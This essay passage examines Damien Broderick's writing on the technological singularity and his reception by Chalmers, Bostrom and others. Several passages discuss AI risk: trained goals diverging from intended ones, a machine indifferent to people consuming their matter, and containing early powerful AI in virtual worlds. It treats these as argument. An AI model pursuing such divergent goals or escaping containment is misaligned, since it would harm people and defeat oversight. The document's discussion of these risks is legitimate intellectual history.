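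Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers do not write a modern AI's goals but adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and that many different goals could produce that behaviour. The book compares this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar contained energy. People now make sweeteners that contain almost none.

A claim about most possible goals may not hold for the goals AI systems end up with. Engineers train systems on human writing and correct them when they misbehave, which may make goals close to human ones much more likely than if goals were picked at random. It is harder to say how close the goals would have to be, or whether anyone would get a second chance after a mistake. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, complained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010) that he had found no clear logical argument for the Institute's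 position, despite having at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He accepted that advanced AI might threaten human existence, but thought the Institute was claiming far more than that.

### *Intelligence Unbound*

Broderick returned to these questions in a 2012 article in a philosophy journal, then edited the collection *Intelligence Unbound* with Russell Blackford, an Australian philosopher and literary critic (Blackford and Broderick, 2014). Most of its 21 chapters are about uploading. In the chapter most directly about AI safety, Goertzel and Joel Pitt propose nine ways to "bias" an open-source AI toward friendliness, a more modest aim than guaranteeing it.

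Anissimov argued in his chapter that progress would be sudden once AIs joined in AI research. Stuart Armstrong and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who worked at Oxford on major risks to humanity, examined past predictions about AI and found that experts had done little better than anyone else. Yudkowsky did not contribute. Broderick again gave other people's ideas an audience, this time in their own words, although by 2014 these writers could also publish elsewhere.

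In his own introduction, "Machines of Loving Grace (Let's Hope)", Broderick expected machines to match and pass the highest human abilities within 25 to 100 years. He based his hardware estimate on a Japanese supercomputer that had needed 40 minutes to simulate one per cent of one second of human brain activity. Emulating a whole brain in real time would take about a quarter of a million times the computing power. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, reaching that level would take about 27 years, and he allowed 30. He added that scientists might find a way to do it sooner on smaller machines, which was closer to the view he had reported in route C. He also repeated the idea that an AI might improve its own source code, this time crediting only Good.

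Broderick now asked directly whether designers could "defang hazardous AIs", whether doing so would amount to slavery, and whether anyone could enforce friendship on minds that had passed beyond human understanding. He left these questions to his contributors and spent most of the introduction on whether an uploaded copy of a person would be the same person.

Broderick's one argument about danger was that species compete most fiercely with their close relatives. Our ancestors wiped out the other hominins but left worms alone. He expected AIs and uploads to face the same pressure. This suggests that the machines most like us would be the most dangerous, and that a very alien mind might leave us alone. Yudkowsky argued instead that a machine with no interest in people could still use the matter they are made of. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger, because humans have also driven many distantly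 related species to extinction by taking their land.

Broderick died in April 2025, and it is unclear what he thought of the language models that appeared in his last years. By late 2026 something like route C had begun, with people still involved. In November, METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. That month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Broderick's moratoriums would have served a similar purpose.

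Gilman (2026) reports in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10 per cent. If the odds are anything like that, Broderick's claim that "the risks are worth taking" needs a much better argument than he gave.

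## How philosophers and historians have placed Broderick

Academic philosophers had their best opportunity to respond to Broderick in 2012, when the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* ran a symposium on the singularity. Two years earlier, the journal had published a long paper on the subject by David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher known for his work on consciousness. Chalmers and the guest editor, Uziel Awret, wanted replies from philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers and others, and received enough to fill two issues (Awret 2012). Broderick contributed a 22-page essay called "Terrible Angels".

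### "Terrible Angels"

In the essay, Broderick claims that nobody can see past the singularity. He borrows two pictures of history from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, time as an arrow and time as a cycle, and argues that if Vinge is right about stacked S-curves, technological time follows neither. There would then be only "opacity", with "no pattern of reasoned expectation to be mapped" and no accident like Chernobyl or Fukushima for people to deplore in advance.

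The argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Kurzweil used the same S-curves to forecast the price of computing decades ahead, so the curves alone don't make the future opaque. The arrival of minds greater than ours might do so, but some things would still be predictable. As Yudkowsky has pointed out, a weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win.

Broderick also tells the story of G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer who wrote a 1961 article called "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative". In 1985 Stine published another, saying that it still was. Broderick asked for an update in 1996, while he was working on *The Spike*, and Stine replied that science fiction was "STILL too conservative!" Broderick admits that Stine's earlier projections had been wildly optimistic and wrong. This makes the story awkward for him, because Stine's mistake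 of expecting too much change is a reason to distrust rising curves rather than to think that the future is about to become unknowable.

Most of the essay surveys how novelists, including Charles Stross in *Accelerando* (2005), have imagined superhuman minds and life after a singularity. An essay with almost the same title had appeared in a collection in 2000, according to Author Wars' listing for *Terrible Angels*. Broderick had at least updated that earlier essay, since the later one refers to Stross's novel and the Fukushima accident of 2011.

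### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers (2010) argued from three premises in *The Singularity*. The first is that people will build AI as intelligent as themselves, probably within centuries. The second is that AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades. The third is that within further decades there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise allows for exceptions, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

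Chalmers wanted to make sceptics say which premise they rejected, and in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) he gave most space to the argument for an intelligence explosion. The AI researcher Drew McDermott, for example, objected that a series of shrinking improvements can approach a limit, just as gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on never add up to more than 2. Chalmers answered that he had defined each step as a gain of at least some fixed amount, so McDermott needed a reason to think machines could not keep taking steps of that size.

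Chalmers discussed Broderick's essay in a single paragraph, together with an article by Eric Steinhart, a philosopher who had written about theology. He described both articles as being about connections to other fields, which he called "fascinating" but said he would not say much about. His one criticism was that very few of the stories Broderick discussed were about an intelligence explosion, and that most were simply about minds greater than ours. He thought John Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932) perhaps came closest. In that story, humans under attack by aliens build systems that design ever smarter systems, until these can win the war. Chalmers had already cited the story in 2010, before he read Broderick's essay.

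The criticism depends on what "singularity" means. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He adopts a sense between the two, Good's intelligence explosion. Broderick mainly used the loose sense, as Vinge often had, which makes more of Broderick's examples relevant.

The two men also disagreed about how much of the future people can foresee, though Chalmers's remarks on the essay do not address this. Chalmers recommended building suitable values into machines and running the first powerful ones inside virtual worlds. That advice makes sense only if people can partly predict what such machines would do. If the future were as opaque as Broderick claimed, nobody could say whether these precautions would help or do harm.

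Awret said even less about the essay, mentioning it only in the list of contributors and a footnote, though he described the other thirteen articles in the first issue at least briefly. He had organised his descriptions around the parts of Chalmers's paper, and a history of science fiction did not fit under any of them, so the omission was not a sign of hostility. Chalmers counted Broderick among the eleven or so contributors who leaned toward expecting a singularity or at least discussed it sympathetically.

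In 2010, Chalmers did not cite *The Spike* or anything else by Broderick, though his bibliography includes four pieces by Yudkowsky, two books by Moravec and four works of fiction. He credits Vinge with introducing the term "singularity" in 1983, and says that Vinge's 1993 article and Kurzweil's 2005 book popularized it.

Chalmers, an Australian philosopher, came to both the idea of an intelligence explosion and the word "singularity" through sources other than Broderick. He recalls thinking about the idea as a graduate student in the early 1990s, and believes he was probably influenced by others. He had certainly come across Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), which discusses it. He found the word on Yudkowsky's website in 1997, the year *The Spike* came out in Melbourne.

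### The claim to be first

Broderick said in 2012 that *The Spike* was the first book-length treatment of the singularity, and an older Wikipedia text included a similar claim. According to the contributor note in the 2014 collection he co-edited with Blackford, it was "the first general treatment of the Singularity", but his role as co-editor means the note is not independent evidence. There is no known independent confirmation. The SF Encyclopedia, for instance, praises the book but does not call it the first.

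Several earlier books covered much of the same ground. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is mainly about molecular nanotechnology but has a chapter on thinking machines. Moravec's *Mind Children* covers robots, uploading and, as Chalmers says, the intelligence explosion. Kurzweil's *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) predicted machines far more intelligent than people. In the same year, the journalist Ed Regis published *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a humorous account of the people involved with these ideas.

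Broderick was therefore not the first to explain superhuman machines to general readers. It is quite plausible, though, that he wrote the first general book about the singularity itself, since none of the four earlier books is organised around that idea. Chalmers's bibliography gives this some indirect support. Apart from Campbell's story, the pre-1997 works it lists that are mainly about the singularity or the intelligence explosion are all articles, by Good, Solomonoff, Vinge and Yudkowsky. But Chalmers was not trying to list every book on the subject, and an obscure earlier one may exist.

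Even if the narrower claim is true, it is weak evidence of influence, because the first book on a subject can have few readers among the people who later write about that subject.

### Histories of the movement

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published one of the early histories of transhumanism, *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). It covers the period from the epic of Gilgamesh to the politics of the 2000s, but Bostrom does not mention Broderick in the text or the references. He covers the singularity through von Neumann, Good and Vinge; nanotechnology through Drexler; and uploading and robotics through Moravec.

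Bostrom also discusses popularisation, the role Broderick had chosen for himself. After describing *Mind Children*, he writes that two books from 1999, Moravec's *Robot* and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, "introduced these ideas to a wider audience". The first edition of *The Spike* had appeared two years earlier. Bostrom names Anders Sandberg, Alexander Chislenko, Hal Finney and Robin Hanson among the more thoughtful regulars of the mid-1990s transhumanist scene, but not Broderick.

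Bostrom was writing about a movement he had helped build. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and his references include a dozen works that he wrote or co-wrote. His history is good evidence of what a leading participant thought important, but not of what a detached historian would conclude. He had probably heard of Broderick, because both men took part in a discussion of Vinge's singularity in the late 1990s, along with Hanson, Sandberg, Max More and three others.

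More and Natasha Vita-More reprinted that discussion in their anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), which also includes a separate essay by Broderick. The editors were participants too, and they evidently thought he belonged in a collection of the movement's important writing, so insiders disagreed about him.

Broderick was not central to Joshua Raulerson's study of the singularity in fiction, although literary scholars would seem more likely to discuss him, as a fellow critic. In the thesis *Singularities* (2010), Raulerson asks how novelists can write about a future they cannot foresee, which is close to the subject of "Terrible Angels". The abstract attributes the problem to Vinge, whose image of "an opaque wall across the future" supplies a section title, and the six novelists it names as the main subjects do not include Broderick. In the book that followed, the summary of the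 chapter *Two Posthumanisms, Three Singularities* (Raulerson, 2013) likewise names Vinge, Rudy Rucker and Stross. Abstracts and summaries have room only for the principal figures, so Raulerson may still cite Broderick in the full text.

Full-length histories came later. Elise Bohan describes her doctoral thesis, *A history of transhumanism* (2018), as the first book-length history of the subject. She wrote it in Sydney, and it runs to more than 400 pages. Her abstract does not name any individual thinkers. Robert Geraci, Apolline Taillandier, Abou Farman, Alexander Thomas, Émile Torres and Adam Becker have also written about the movement or the ideas behind it. Bostrom's omission of Broderick does not indicate how any of these writers treats him.

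### Popular accounts and obituaries

Shorter accounts of the singularity usually go from Vinge to Kurzweil. A 2010 article in the Canadian magazine *Maisonneuve* says the idea did not originate with Kurzweil and traces it back to Vinge in 1993. The online project Critical Posthumanism traces the idea from Good to Vinge and credits Vinge's 1993 paper with popularising the term.

The Australian economist John Quiggin gave a similar history in his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, reposted as *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). He begins with the conversation between von Neumann and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, then says that Vinge popularised the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, and Kurzweil later. He does not mention Broderick in this history, although a Melbourne publisher had brought out Broderick's book on the same subject eight years before the review.

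Promotional biographies of Broderick describe his influence more favorably. Open Road's calls *The Spike* an Australian popular-science bestseller but gives no sales figures. Another, on the retail site BingeBooks, says Arthur C. Clarke strongly recommended the book in the revised edition of *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke's book about prediction. Clarke's recommendation is easy to check, so it is probably genuine. If both claims are right, *The Spike* reached a fair number of readers, including Clarke, without becoming part of the standard history.

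Writers who paid tribute to Broderick in 2025 also remembered him for other things. The obituary in *Suggest*, a minor outlet, mentions his early use of the term "virtual reality" and lists *The Spike* among his non-fiction. It quotes Sandberg, who called him "an incisive thinker about fiction and the future". Ramona Koval's *Vale Damien Broderick, Australian SF writer, thinker and futurist* reprints a 1999 radio interview in which Broderick says he was trying "to confront the reality of exponential change", and admits that decades of reading science fiction had probably given him a "more louche approach" to it than most people have. Neither Koval's title nor Sandberg's tribute describes him mainly as a theorist of the singularity.

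### Why his profile stayed low

No source directly explains why Broderick's name dropped out of the usual account. Several reasons are likely, but the evidence for each is circumstantial.

Broderick was, as he said, a synthesiser, and scholars tend to cite whoever had an idea first. Chalmers did this by going back to Good, Vinge and the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. But this can't be the whole reason, because Chalmers and Bostrom also give credit for spreading the ideas, and they give it to Kurzweil.

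Publication in Australia may explain part of that choice. The American edition appeared in 2001, two years after Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, so Broderick lost most of his head start in the largest market. Distance does not explain why he is also missing from Chalmers's bibliography and Quiggin's short history, since both men are Australian.

Broderick also had no organisation behind him. Drexler had the Foresight Institute, More the Extropy Institute and Yudkowsky the Singularity Institute, and Bostrom's history is partly about groups like these. The best evidence that they mattered comes from Chalmers. He says an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference run by the Singularity Institute, spurred him to think further about the subject. But Vinge had no such organisation either, and nearly every account includes him.

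The most important difference between Vinge and Broderick may be that Vinge called the idea the "singularity". Many histories of the singularity are partly histories of the term. Chalmers, Bostrom and Quiggin all mention a conversation between Ulam and von Neumann, which Ulam recorded in a few lines of a 1958 tribute, because the word appears in it. Broderick called his book *The Spike*, and neither of its English subtitles included "singularity", so anyone tracing the word through titles would have missed it.
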